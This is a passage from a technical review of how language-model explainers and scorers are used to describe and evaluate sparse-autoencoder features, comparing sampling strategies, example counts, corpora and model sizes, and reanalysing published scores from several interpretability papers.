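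Most of the weaker passages must also have fitted the food description. To reach a detection accuracy of 0.89, the scorer had to recognize at least 78% of the active passages, even if it made no mistakes on the inactive ones, and only 10% of the active test passages came from the top decile. The pattern was present in the random examples, but the explainer missed it, perhaps because it focused on the grammar of the marked words, and a more capable explainer might have found it.

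The two failures therefore have different causes. The top examples of the "buffer" feature showed none of its other uses, so even a better model could only have guessed at them. The random examples of the food feature did contain the relevant evidence, but the explainer misread it.

Paulo and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common either failure is. But since scoring takes little compute, a researcher who cares about individual features could write one explanation from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores better. The researcher would then need to score the chosen explanation on new passages, because the better of two noisy scores is too high on average.

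### How the test passages determine the winner

Paulo and colleagues also broke the scores down by activation strength. With explanations from top examples, the scorer was better at rejecting inactive passages but worse at recognizing active ones, especially in the lowest activation deciles. With explanations from random or quantile samples, accuracy also fell on weak activations, but less steeply.

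The researcher's choice of test passages can therefore decide which explanation scores higher. In an invented example with the same pattern as the measured results, a scorer using a narrow explanation recognizes 95% of active passages in the top three deciles and 60% of the other active passages, and correctly rejects 95% of inactive ones. With a broad explanation, it recognizes 80% of active passages at every strength and rejects 90% of inactive ones.

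On a test that uses only the top three deciles, the narrow explanation has an accuracy of (0.95 + 0.95)/2 = 0.95 and the broad one (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85. On a test that covers all deciles equally, the scorer recognizes 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 70.5% of active passages with the narrow explanation. The narrow explanation's accuracy falls to (0.705 + 0.95)/2 = 0.83, while the broad one's stays at 0.85.

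| Test passages | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Top three deciles and random inactive passages | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| All deciles and random inactive passages | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| All deciles and harder inactive passages | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In this example, the narrow explanation scores higher whenever more than 43% of the active test passages come from the top three deciles. Many tests are well above that level. The usual simulation test mixes top passages with random text, and van der Ben and colleagues compute detection scores from top-activating passages. The narrow explanation would probably also get a higher clarity score, because texts written from it would express the feature's strongest use and the score does not penalize leaving out other uses.

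Paulo and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work, in which researchers wrote explanations from top examples and then tested them on a small part of the activation distribution. Such a test can't detect failures elsewhere in the distribution. But a test that covers all deciles equally also favors one kind of explanation, so the results above don't show that random or quantile sampling is better for every purpose.

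#### Whether weak activations should count equally

Weak activations arguably deserve less weight. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to the feature's main pattern and harder to score, especially in SAEs with fewer features. Some may be noise that explanations need not cover. Weak activations also affect the subject model less. The SAE adds fᵢ(x)dᵢ to its reconstruction of the model's activity, so an activation at a tenth of the feature's maximum contributes a tenth as much as the maximum would.

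A feature's typical activation is much weaker than its maximum, so someone who finds a feature active in a sentence and looks up its explanation will usually be looking at an ordinary activation. An explanation that fits only the passages where the feature is most active could easily mislead that person. But sampling only those passages may be the better choice for a monitor that raises an alarm only when a feature is very active.

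#### Harder inactive passages

The bottom row of the table shows what could happen with inactive passages that resemble the active ones. In the example, the broad explanation is 9.5 percentage points ahead on active passages from all deciles and five points behind on random inactive passages. If harder inactive passages widen the five-point gap to more than 9.5 points, the narrow explanation scores higher overall again. The table assumes a 15-point gap, with the scorer rejecting 75% of the harder passages when given the narrow explanation and 60% when given the broad one.

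EleutherAI tested more difficult passages in its 2024 experiments. For each feature, it found the ten other features with the most similar directions and used their top passages as the inactive items. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. Accuracy rose again when the passages came from less similar features.

Part of this drop is an artifact. Similar features are often active on the same passages, and EleutherAI did not remove passages that also activated the original feature, so the scorer could lose points for correct answers. If a share c of the supposedly inactive passages actually activated the feature, even a perfect scorer with a perfect explanation would have a balanced accuracy of 1 − c/2. That falls to chance (0.5) only if all of those passages activated the feature. Unless nearly all of them did, many of the explanations must also have been too vague to distinguish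 the feature from similar ones.

More recent tests deal with the overlap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages on which a similar feature is active but the feature in question is not, and reports these results separately from those for random inactive passages. For each feature, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses ten near misses and ten passages with zero activation.

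Paulo and colleagues tested explanations from top, random and quantile sampling only on how well they distinguished active passages from random inactive ones, which seldom reveals that an explanation is too broad. The advantage of random and quantile sampling could shrink or disappear on a harder test.

### How many examples

Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of examples, from 10 to 60. The table gives the median scores.

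| Examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised all three medians by 0.03 or 0.04, which is between two and three standard errors for each. Increasing it from 40 to 60 changed them by at most 0.01, which could easily be chance. The fuzzing gain from 10 to 40 examples came mostly from features with poor explanations. The lower quartile rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while the upper quartile rose only from 0.85 to 0.86.

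*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* describes these results as flat from 10 to 60 examples and uses 16. This is a slight overstatement, because all three scores rose between 10 and 40. But using 16 probably lowers the scores by only about 0.02, and the loss would affect every method compared using the same number.

Puri and colleagues tested 5, 15 and 50 example sentences on both SAE features and neurons.

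| Subject of the explanations | Sentences | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 15 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2b neurons | 5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2b neurons | 15 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2b neurons | 50 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

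All six sets of scores rose modestly with the number of example sentences. Five examples took up an average of 333 tokens, and fifty took up 2,507. For SAE features, clarity rose by 0.04, about half the gain from 20 few-shot demonstrations. Neurons gained slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Neurons scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher than SAE features on clarity throughout, so the number of examples would not have changed the outcome of that comparison.

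#### Why the gains level off

Probability explains part of this pattern. Suppose 5% of a feature's activations belong to a secondary use, such as the "Buffy" passages of the "buffer" feature. The chance that n random examples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Random examples | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
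| 60 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The chance that the examples include the use at least once more than doubles between 10 and 40 examples, then rises by only 0.08 between 40 and 60. If the explainer mentions a use only when at least two examples show it, going from 40 to 60 should still help noticeably. But the scores did not improve, perhaps because the explainer is worse at keeping track of so many passages, or because it is instructed to write a short description and leaves out rare uses.

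Mentioning a rare use of a feature in its explanation has only a small effect on the score. A use that makes up 5% of activations makes up about 5% of the active test passages, or 2.5% of the whole test when half the passages are inactive, so mentioning it can raise accuracy by at most 0.025. Going from 10 to 40 examples raises the chance that the explainer sees such a use by 0.47, for an average gain of about 0.01. The measured gain of 0.03 would require several such uses per feature or a better description of the main use.

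Under top sampling, though, if the secondary use activates the feature only weakly, it will never appear among the top passages, no matter how many the researcher adds. Puri and colleagues used a form of top sampling throughout, so the extra sentences could correct accidents, such as five examples that all happen to be about football, but could not reveal a use that occurs only at low activations.

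More examples may also make explanations more general, which lowers scores only slightly when the inactive test passages are random. But clarity also rose with the number of examples, and vague explanations tend to do badly on clarity. This suggests that greater generality does not fully account for the higher scores.

### Random passages from the corpus

Paulo and colleagues sampled random examples only from passages on which the feature was active, whereas the original neuron experiments by Bills and colleagues used random text from the corpus. This difference may explain why random sampling had an advantage for Paulo and colleagues, while Bills and colleagues, according to Atkinson and Feucht, got better explanations from strongly activating examples than from random ones.

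Random text seldom activates a given neuron strongly, and SAE features activate even more rarely. If one passage in a thousand activated a feature, 40 random passages would include an active one only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, the explainer would have no evidence of what the feature responds to. The two findings are therefore compatible. Strong activations are more informative than mostly inactive text, but a sample drawn from all the active passages can be even more informative.

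Random sampling is also harder to apply to neurons than to SAE features. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, so it can be counted as active wherever it is non-zero. GPT-2's neurons have small non-zero values on almost every token, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff for "active" before sampling passages.

### The choice of corpus

Paulo and colleagues compared explanations based on RedPajama-v2 with those based on the Pile, which is closer to the text used to train the SAE. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile, and the median embedding scores were 0.67 and 0.69, respectively. Both differences are about one and a half standard errors, so their conclusion that the corpus matters little is reasonable for these two collections.

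That conclusion applies only to features that were active often enough to test. The standard test needs 100 active passages, plus 40 for the explainer. In the SAE with 131,000 features, 30% of features in an average layer were active fewer than 200 times in the RedPajama sample, compared with 15% in the Pile. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, the RedPajama figure was about 10%.

Requiring a minimum number of activations would exclude a much larger share of the bigger SAE's features. The remaining features would be those that activate more often, which may be easier or harder to explain than the rare ones. The corpus could therefore affect a comparison between SAEs of different sizes even if it didn't change any single feature's score.

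Van der Ben and colleagues used a wider range of text: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. For features of Pythia-160M, the average detection score varied only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four sources, while the average simulation score varied from 0.567 to 0.705. Two papers' simulation scores could therefore differ by 0.14 just because the papers used different corpora.

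Scores for individual features were far less stable than the averages. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how well each feature's scores agreed across corpora and across different random draws of examples from the same corpus. As before, 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. They ran the experiment on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

| Score | Different corpora, Pythia | Different corpora, Apertus | Different draws, Pythia | Different draws, Apertus |
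|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Low agreement across corpora may be reasonable for specialized features. For example, a feature for a programming keyword may deserve a high score on GitHub code and a low one on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so specialized features can't explain all of the disagreement.

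A feature's simulation or purity score on one draw of examples gave almost no information about its score on the next, even though every draw took ten passages from the same pool of the feature's 100 top passages. A change of corpus or a shift to weakly activating examples therefore can't explain the differences between draws.

Averaging over several draws would raise the agreement. If one draw has agreement r, the average of m independent draws has agreement mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). For Pythia, where the detection agreement is 0.18, a researcher would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75, the level that van der Ben and colleagues call good.

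The instability matters most to researchers who use scores to pick out features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best-scoring features on the Pile with the ten best on C4 and found only 0.68 times the overlap expected by chance. With about 250 features, chance alone would give an average of 0.4 shared features, which is too few to show that the overlap was really below chance. The comparison suggests only that the top ten on one corpus were little or no guide to the top ten on the other.

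In a comparison of two SAEs' average scores, these errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of features, but the choice between top and broader sampling shifts the average. This changes fuzzing scores by 0.03 to 0.04, about as much as the gap that Paulo and colleagues found between their SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 features. Comparing one SAE explained from top examples with another explained from random examples could therefore create or hide a difference of that size.

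Using the same sampling method for both SAEs removes most of this problem, but possibly not all of it. Researchers at EleutherAI had the impression, which they described as anecdotal, that random sampling may harm explanations in SAEs with fewer features, where passages at different activation strengths are more varied. If so, random sampling would widen the gap in explanation quality between a small SAE and a large one. Testing this would require running both sampling methods on SAEs of several sizes.

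### Quantile sampling in recent pipelines

Top sampling is still common. *Circuit Insights* (2025) says most earlier work used it, but instead divides each feature's activations into 20 quantile bins and gives extra weight to the rare strong activations. *DECODE* (2026) takes five passages from each of four bins. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten top passages with five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. A mixture like this might have helped with both features described above, because the explainer would have been shown both the strongest food passages, where the pattern is clear, and the weaker uses of "buff".

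Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a classifier from SAE features to detect AI-written text in a way that people could inspect. They used explanation scores to decide automatically which features to keep.

For each feature, they divided documents into quantile bins by maximum activation and added a separate bin of inactive documents. The explainer received ten documents spread across the bins. The scorer then predicted the bin for each of 50 documents, and the score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual bins. In their main comparison, the classifier kept only features that scored above 0.7.

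Explanations score well on this test if they distinguish strong activations from weak ones, so an explanation that covered only the strongest use would probably score badly. But ten documents are too few to reliably include rarer uses. By the calculation above, even ten active documents would include a use that makes up 5% of activations only 40% of the time, and some of the ten are inactive.

Dugan and colleagues may have weakened the evidence further by highlighting only tokens whose activation was more than 10% of the feature's maximum. A passage from the lowest bin could therefore reach the explainer with nothing marked. If the explainer then missed the pattern and the score fell below 0.7, the classifier would lose a feature that a better sample might have made usable.

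## Controlled tests of explainer and scorer size

A good sample of passages helps only if the explainer notices what the passages have in common. The scorer's ability also matters, because a weak scorer can give wrong answers even when the explanation is right. When one model does both jobs, switching to a larger one changes both the explanations and how they are tested. The most informative experiments therefore change the model in one role and keep the other fixed.

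Model size is only a rough guide to ability. The Llama models have published sizes (8b means 8 billion parameters), but Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of their models, so comparisons across companies measure overall capability rather than size.

### From small explainers to GPT-4o

Puri and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote the highest-scoring explanations in the original neuron experiments. Paulo and colleagues similarly compared explanations of SAE features from three language models and from humans.

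| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Replacing Llama 8b with Llama 70b as the explainer raised every score. The fuzzing score rose by 0.06, about five standard errors, and the detection score by 0.04, about three. Claude did no better than Llama 70b on fuzzing and only 0.01 better on detection, and the human explanations scored about the same. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off, though they acknowledge they had not optimized the prompt for Claude.

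Llama 8b's fuzzing and detection scores may be unreliable. Their medians and quartiles, six figures in all, are identical to those Paulo and colleagues report from a separate test in which Llama 8b was the scorer, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers may have copied a row into the wrong table, or used a single run in which Llama 8b was both explainer and scorer. Either way, some or all of the 0.06 difference could be due to the scorer. The embedding score avoids this problem because it uses a separate embedding model. On that measure, Llama 8b scores 0.03 lower than Llama 70b, a little over two standard errors.

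The human explanations had their largest lead, 0.06, on the simulation score, but it is hard to tell how reliable that lead is. Their published quartiles are 0.32 and 0.39, which would make the lead about eight standard errors. Quartiles this close are surprising, though, because Paulo and colleagues also describe individual features with simulation scores of 0.04 and 0.73. If the standard deviation across features were 0.2, which is a guess, the lead would be only about two standard errors with 100 features.

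Puri and colleagues tested six explainers on Gemma Scope features, with GPT-4o mini evaluating all the explanations.

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1b | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3b | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

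Scores improved most between the 1b and 3b models. The 1b model often failed to follow the required answer format, so its low scores partly reflect unusable answers. Between Llama 8b and Llama 70b, clarity, responsiveness and purity each rose by 0.03 or 0.04. Faithfulness rose from 0.10 with the 1b model to 0.15 with the 3b, but no larger model scored above 0.19. A more capable explainer may not improve faithfulness much, because it sees only the passages that activate a feature and not the feature's effects.

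Clarity did not level off at 70b. GPT-4o scored 0.07 higher than Llama 70b, a difference of at least three standard errors. But GPT-4o mini wrote the texts for the clarity test, and it may work better with descriptions from itself or a closely related model. Its own results as an explainer are consistent with this. It beat Llama 70b by 0.04 on clarity but tied on responsiveness and purity, for which the evaluating model rates existing passages instead of writing new ones. Repeating the test with an evaluating model from another company would show how much of GPT-4o's lead comes from better explanations.

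A better prompt can help about as much as a better explainer. With twenty few-shot demonstrations, the scores were almost identical to GPT-4o's in the table above. The explainer in those tests was probably GPT-4o mini, since the scores with two demonstrations nearly match that model's row. Adding demonstrations is also much cheaper than switching to GPT-4o, which costs about 17 times as much per explanation as GPT-4o mini, according to *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

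### Whether the gains continue with stronger models

The similar scores of Llama 70b, Claude and the human explanations have at least two possible causes. Llama 70b may already describe most features about as well as a short text can. Or the tests may be too easy, since a more precise explanation improves the score little when the inactive passages are random. Vague explanations lose more points on tests based on newly written text.

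*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with newer explainers. It uses three sets of explanations from Neuronpedia: the default set, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o mini, one by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one by GPT-5. For each explanation, another model wrote ten sentences that should activate the feature. A sentence counted as a success if its strongest activation was above half of the feature's recorded maximum. The table shows the percentage of successes over 300 features per layer.

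| Subject model and layer | Default explanations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9b, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9b, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 27b, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2 27b, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 |

Differences like these have a standard error of about two percentage points, judging by the confidence intervals that He and colleagues published for one layer. The stronger models' leads of 18 to 22 points on Gemma 2 9b and Llama 3.1 8b are therefore far too large to be due to chance. The pattern is much weaker on Gemma 2 27b. At layer 10, Claude leads the default explanations by about seven points, while GPT-5 is slightly behind them. At layer 22, neither model's lead is clearly more than chance.

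Human judgments also favor the stronger explainers. In a test by He and colleagues, three people chose which of two similar texts would activate a feature, given only its explanation. Out of 50 features, they chose correctly for an average of 31.0 with the default explanations, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 40.7 with Claude's. Guessing would give 25. With only 50 features, Claude's lead over the default explanations is about two standard errors, or somewhat more if everyone saw the same features.

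He and colleagues also tested how well explanations distinguish unrelated features. They took the tenth of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many had explanations among the most similar tenth of all pairs. The share was 15.9% for the default explanations and 6.7% for Claude's, compared with about 10% if explanation similarity were unrelated to direction similarity. The default explanations were therefore often too generic to tell features apart.

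#### The prompts may also have differed

He and colleagues don't describe the prompts that produced the Neuronpedia explanations, and Neuronpedia offers more than one method. Boggust and colleagues compared two. The older method gives the explainer five top passages in Bills and colleagues' token-by-token layout, while the newer one gives it twenty in a bracketed layout based on Paulo and colleagues'. Both used GPT-4o mini, but average clarity on Gemma 2 2b was 0.34 with the older method and 0.59 with the newer one.

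This difference of 0.25 comes from changing the layout, the number of passages and the instructions together, while the model stayed the same. Clarity and the success rate in the table above are different measures, but both depend on whether text written from the explanation activates the feature. If the default explanations came from the older method and Claude's and GPT-5's came from the newer one, the method alone could account for most of the gap between them.

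The default explanations for Gemma 2 27b may also have been produced differently from the others. He and colleagues trained an explainer to imitate the default explanations of each subject model. For Gemma 2 9b and Llama 3.1 8b, it writes plain phrases such as "technical terms related to Bluetooth Low Energy". For Gemma 2 27b, its explanations begin with "The neuron fires on", which it presumably learned from the defaults. A different prompt or model might have made those defaults harder to beat, which would explain why the gap nearly disappears.

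The 2026 results show that newer explanations can be much better than many already on Neuronpedia, but not how much of the improvement comes from stronger explainers. A controlled test would give GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 the same passages and prompt. The claim that gains level off at 70b is reasonable for detection and fuzzing with random inactive passages, but doubtful for tests that score precise explanations higher.

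Stronger explainers still make basic errors. One Llama 3.1 8b feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 explained it as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", and the example sentence written from that explanation did not activate the feature at all. He et al. chose this case to illustrate the advantage of their method, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

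### Training a small explainer

A small model trained specifically to explain features might do as well as a much larger one. Transluce, a research lab, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8b on the neuron descriptions that scored best by simulation. Puri and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-4o mini, but they found its descriptions weaker on purity, which its training had not targeted.

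He and colleagues went further and removed the passages from the explainer's input. They gave the explainer the feature's direction dᵢ by adding it to the explainer's internal activity at a placeholder token in the prompt. The explainer was an instruction-tuned version of the subject model, so the direction had the right number of entries. The training had three stages:

1. The explainer learned to reproduce Neuronpedia's default explanations, using 10,000 to 40,000 features per layer.
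2. For each of several thousand other features, it wrote six candidate explanations. Another model wrote four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score was the strongest activation in any of them. The explainer then learned to prefer the best candidate over a plausible one that scored lower.
3. The researchers repeated this preference training with candidates from the improved explainer.

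The explainer did worse after the first stage than after either later stage. The first round of preference training brought most of the improvement, including a 20-point gain on a test of whether sentences written to match the explanation activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. Imitation alone is therefore not enough to explain the results.

The finished explainer had the highest rate of activating sentences on all six layers, beating the better of Claude and GPT-5 by 2.7 to 9.3 points. It should do best on this measure because its training rewarded text that activates the feature. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but both measured nearly the same skill. On the comparison with unrelated sentences, the explainer led GPT-5 by only 0.3 points at one layer of Gemma 2 9b and trailed it by two points at the other. In the human test, it averaged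 43.7 out of 50, three points above Claude, but that difference could easily be chance.

The lead over GPT-5 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8b, one of the closer comparisons, is less certain than it looks. He and colleagues found a significant difference of 5.9 points, but their test used a success rate of 52.5% for GPT-5, while their main results give 54.5%. With the higher figure, the lead is 3.9 points, or about two standard errors.

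#### A model explaining its own features

In *SAEExplainer*, the explainer and the subject model are nearly the same model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether that similarity helps. They trained several models to explain SAE features of Llama 3.1 8b from the features' directions, using Neuronpedia explanations as training data. For explainers whose internal width differs from that of Llama 3.1 8b, they added a learned projection matrix that converts each direction into one the explainer can take as input.

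The test covered 1,550 features that the explainers had not seen in training. It measured how closely each new explanation resembled Neuronpedia's, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, and how well the new explanation predicted activations.

| Explainer | Similarity to Neuronpedia's explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.762 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 8b | 0.703 | 0.406 |
| Llama 3.1 70b, projection starting from random values | 0.639 | 0.395 |
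| Llama 3.1 70b, projection trained in advance | 0.741 | 0.452 |
| Copying the explanation of the most similar training feature | 0.585 | 0.337 |

Llama 8b explained its own features better than the similarly sized Qwen3 8b did. It also beat the much larger Llama 70b when the projection started from random values. When the researchers first trained the projection to match the two models' internal activity, Llama 70b tied with Llama 8b on simulation and came within 0.02 on similarity. The larger model therefore had trouble mainly with reading the direction rather than describing the feature.

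These results show that a small model can do well when its task is to read its own internal directions. The advantage was greatest with little training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 8b had reached 71% of its final similarity score, while Qwen3 8b had reached 35%. The results don't show that an 8b model can replace a larger one in the ordinary pipeline, where the explainer reads passages and needs no access to another model's internal activity.

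Training also doesn't entirely remove the need for larger explainers, since other models wrote the explanations used as training data. Errors in those explanations affect the test too. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the trained explainer received a similarity score of zero. Neuronpedia's explanation was at fault in about 44% of them, and only about 28% were clear errors by the trained explainer. The similarity score therefore understates the quality of the trained explainer's explanations.

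### Larger scorers

Paulo and colleagues also gave the same explanations to three different scorers.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The fuzzing and detection figures for Llama 8b also appear in the explainer test, so their source is uncertain. With Claude, the fuzzing score was no higher than with Llama 70b, and the detection score was slightly lower. Claude did better at simulation, which is harder than answering yes or no.

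Claude's simulation scores also agreed more closely than Llama 70b's with the other scores. On the 100 features that both models scored, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing was 0.69 with Llama 70b and 0.75 with Claude. Correlations with the other three scores rose by similar amounts, which suggests that Claude's predictions contained less random error. The extra cost is harder to justify for fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fuzzing 100,000 features would cost about $6,200 with Claude and $676 with Llama 70b. Using an embedding model with 7 billion parameters instead of 400 million also made little difference to the embedding scores.

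Puri and colleagues compared scorers by having GPT-4o rate about 288,000 passages on FADE's scale from 0 (concept absent) to 2 (clearly present), then measuring how often other models gave the same rating.

| Evaluating model | Agreement on 0s | Agreement on 1s | Agreement on 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1b | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3b | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
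| Llama 3.3 70b | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

Puri and colleagues also report a "valid" percentage for each model, which rises from 8.8% for Llama 1b to 72.2% for Llama 3b and to between 88% and 89% for Llama 70b and GPT-4o mini. They describe it as the percentage of correctly classified samples. That can't be right for the 1b model, because 8.8% is lower than the rates for all three ratings, and an overall rate must fall within their range. The figure is probably the share of answers in a usable format.

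Overall agreement would be misleading anyway, because GPT-4o gave a 0 to about 85% of the passages. A scorer that always answered 0, regardless of the passage, would agree with it 85% of the time. Llama 70b's overall agreement is slightly lower, at 84%, if its three rates are weighted by how common each rating was. The separate rates are more informative and show steady improvement from 3b to 70b on both 0s and 2s.

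They also show that scorers can err in different directions. Llama 70b recognized more of the passages that GPT-4o had given a 2, while GPT-4o mini was better at recognizing 0s. Errors on 0s strongly affect purity because concepts are so often absent. Llama 70b disagreed with GPT-4o on about 27,000 of the 0s. If it gave only a quarter of these a 2, then among the passages GPT-4o had rated 0 or 2, more than a quarter of those Llama 70b counted as clear examples would be wrong.

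GPT-4o's ratings are only a reference point, so agreeing with them doesn't prove a rating correct, and GPT-4o mini may agree with them partly because the two models are related. Still, the smallest models' agreement is low enough to support Puri and colleagues' advice against using evaluating models smaller than 8B.

### How scorer errors affect a comparison

Random scorer errors lower scores in a predictable way. Suppose that a perfect scorer with a given explanation would answer a share a of the test items correctly. A real scorer makes the same judgments but reverses each one with probability e. It is then correct when the original answer was right and stays unchanged, or when the original answer was wrong and gets reversed:

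measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5)

| True accuracy | Measured with e = 0.05 | Measured with e = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Scorer errors at rate e move every score toward 0.5 and multiply the gaps between scores by 1 − 2e. If e is below 0.5 and the same for every feature, a better explanation still gets a higher expected score. This also holds for a scorer that tends to answer "no", as long as the test uses balanced accuracy. If the scorer turns a share p of "yes" answers into "no" and a share q of "no" answers into "yes", the factor becomes 1 − p − q, again the same for every feature.

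A weaker scorer makes a real difference harder to detect. Median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 with Llama 70b to 0.70 with Llama 8b. If Llama 70b made no errors, this drop would correspond to an error rate of about 0.115 for Llama 8b. At that rate, a gap of 0.03 between two SAEs would shrink to 0.023. The spread of scores across features did not shrink with it, as the interquartile range was 0.19 with Llama 70b and 0.21 with Llama 8b. A researcher using Llama 8b would therefore need about twice as many features to detect the difference equally well.

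#### When errors vary between features

That wider spread suggests that Llama 8b erred more often on some features than on others. Uniform errors would have moved the upper quartile closer to 0.5 and narrowed the range.

| Fuzzing score | Llama 70b | Llama 8b if errors were uniform | Llama 8b as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Upper quartile | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

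To produce the reported quartiles, the error rate would have to be about 0.21 at the lower quartile and 0.07 at the upper one. Detection scores show the same pattern. This suggests that the smaller scorer struggled most with features that already had low scores. The evidence is indirect, because the features near a quartile may differ between scorers, and because the Llama 8b figures may measure the explanations it wrote rather than its scoring.

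A scorer that makes more errors on one SAE's features than on another's can rank the two SAEs in the wrong order. Suppose one SAE has mostly concrete features, such as particular words. Its explanations have a true accuracy of 0.78, and the scorer's error rate on them is 0.05. Another SAE has more abstract features, with a true accuracy of 0.82 and an error rate of 0.15. The measured accuracies would be 0.75 and 0.72, so the SAE with the better explanations would score lower. Scoring more features would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A better check is to rescore a few hundred features from each SAE with a stronger scorer and see whether the gap changes.

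### Replacing both models at once

Boggust and colleagues developed semantic regexes, which describe features in a formal notation instead of ordinary sentences. The notation can specify an exact string, any form of a word or any member of a category, and can limit the match to a particular context. They compared these descriptions with those from Neuronpedia's older and newer methods on 520 GPT-2 features, using GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. They then repeated the comparison with GPT-4o in both roles to check whether a stronger model would change the results.

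| Description method | Model in both roles | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Neuronpedia method | GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Older Neuronpedia method | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Newer Neuronpedia method | GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Newer Neuronpedia method | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
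| Semantic regexes | GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Semantic regexes | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The newer method scored highest on all five measures with either model. Semantic regexes were slightly ahead of the older method on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness with GPT-4o mini, but behind it on all three with GPT-4o. Boggust and colleagues therefore overstate their findings when they conclude that the choice of model does not change relative performance, and that the gains from GPT-4o were uniform and within experimental noise.

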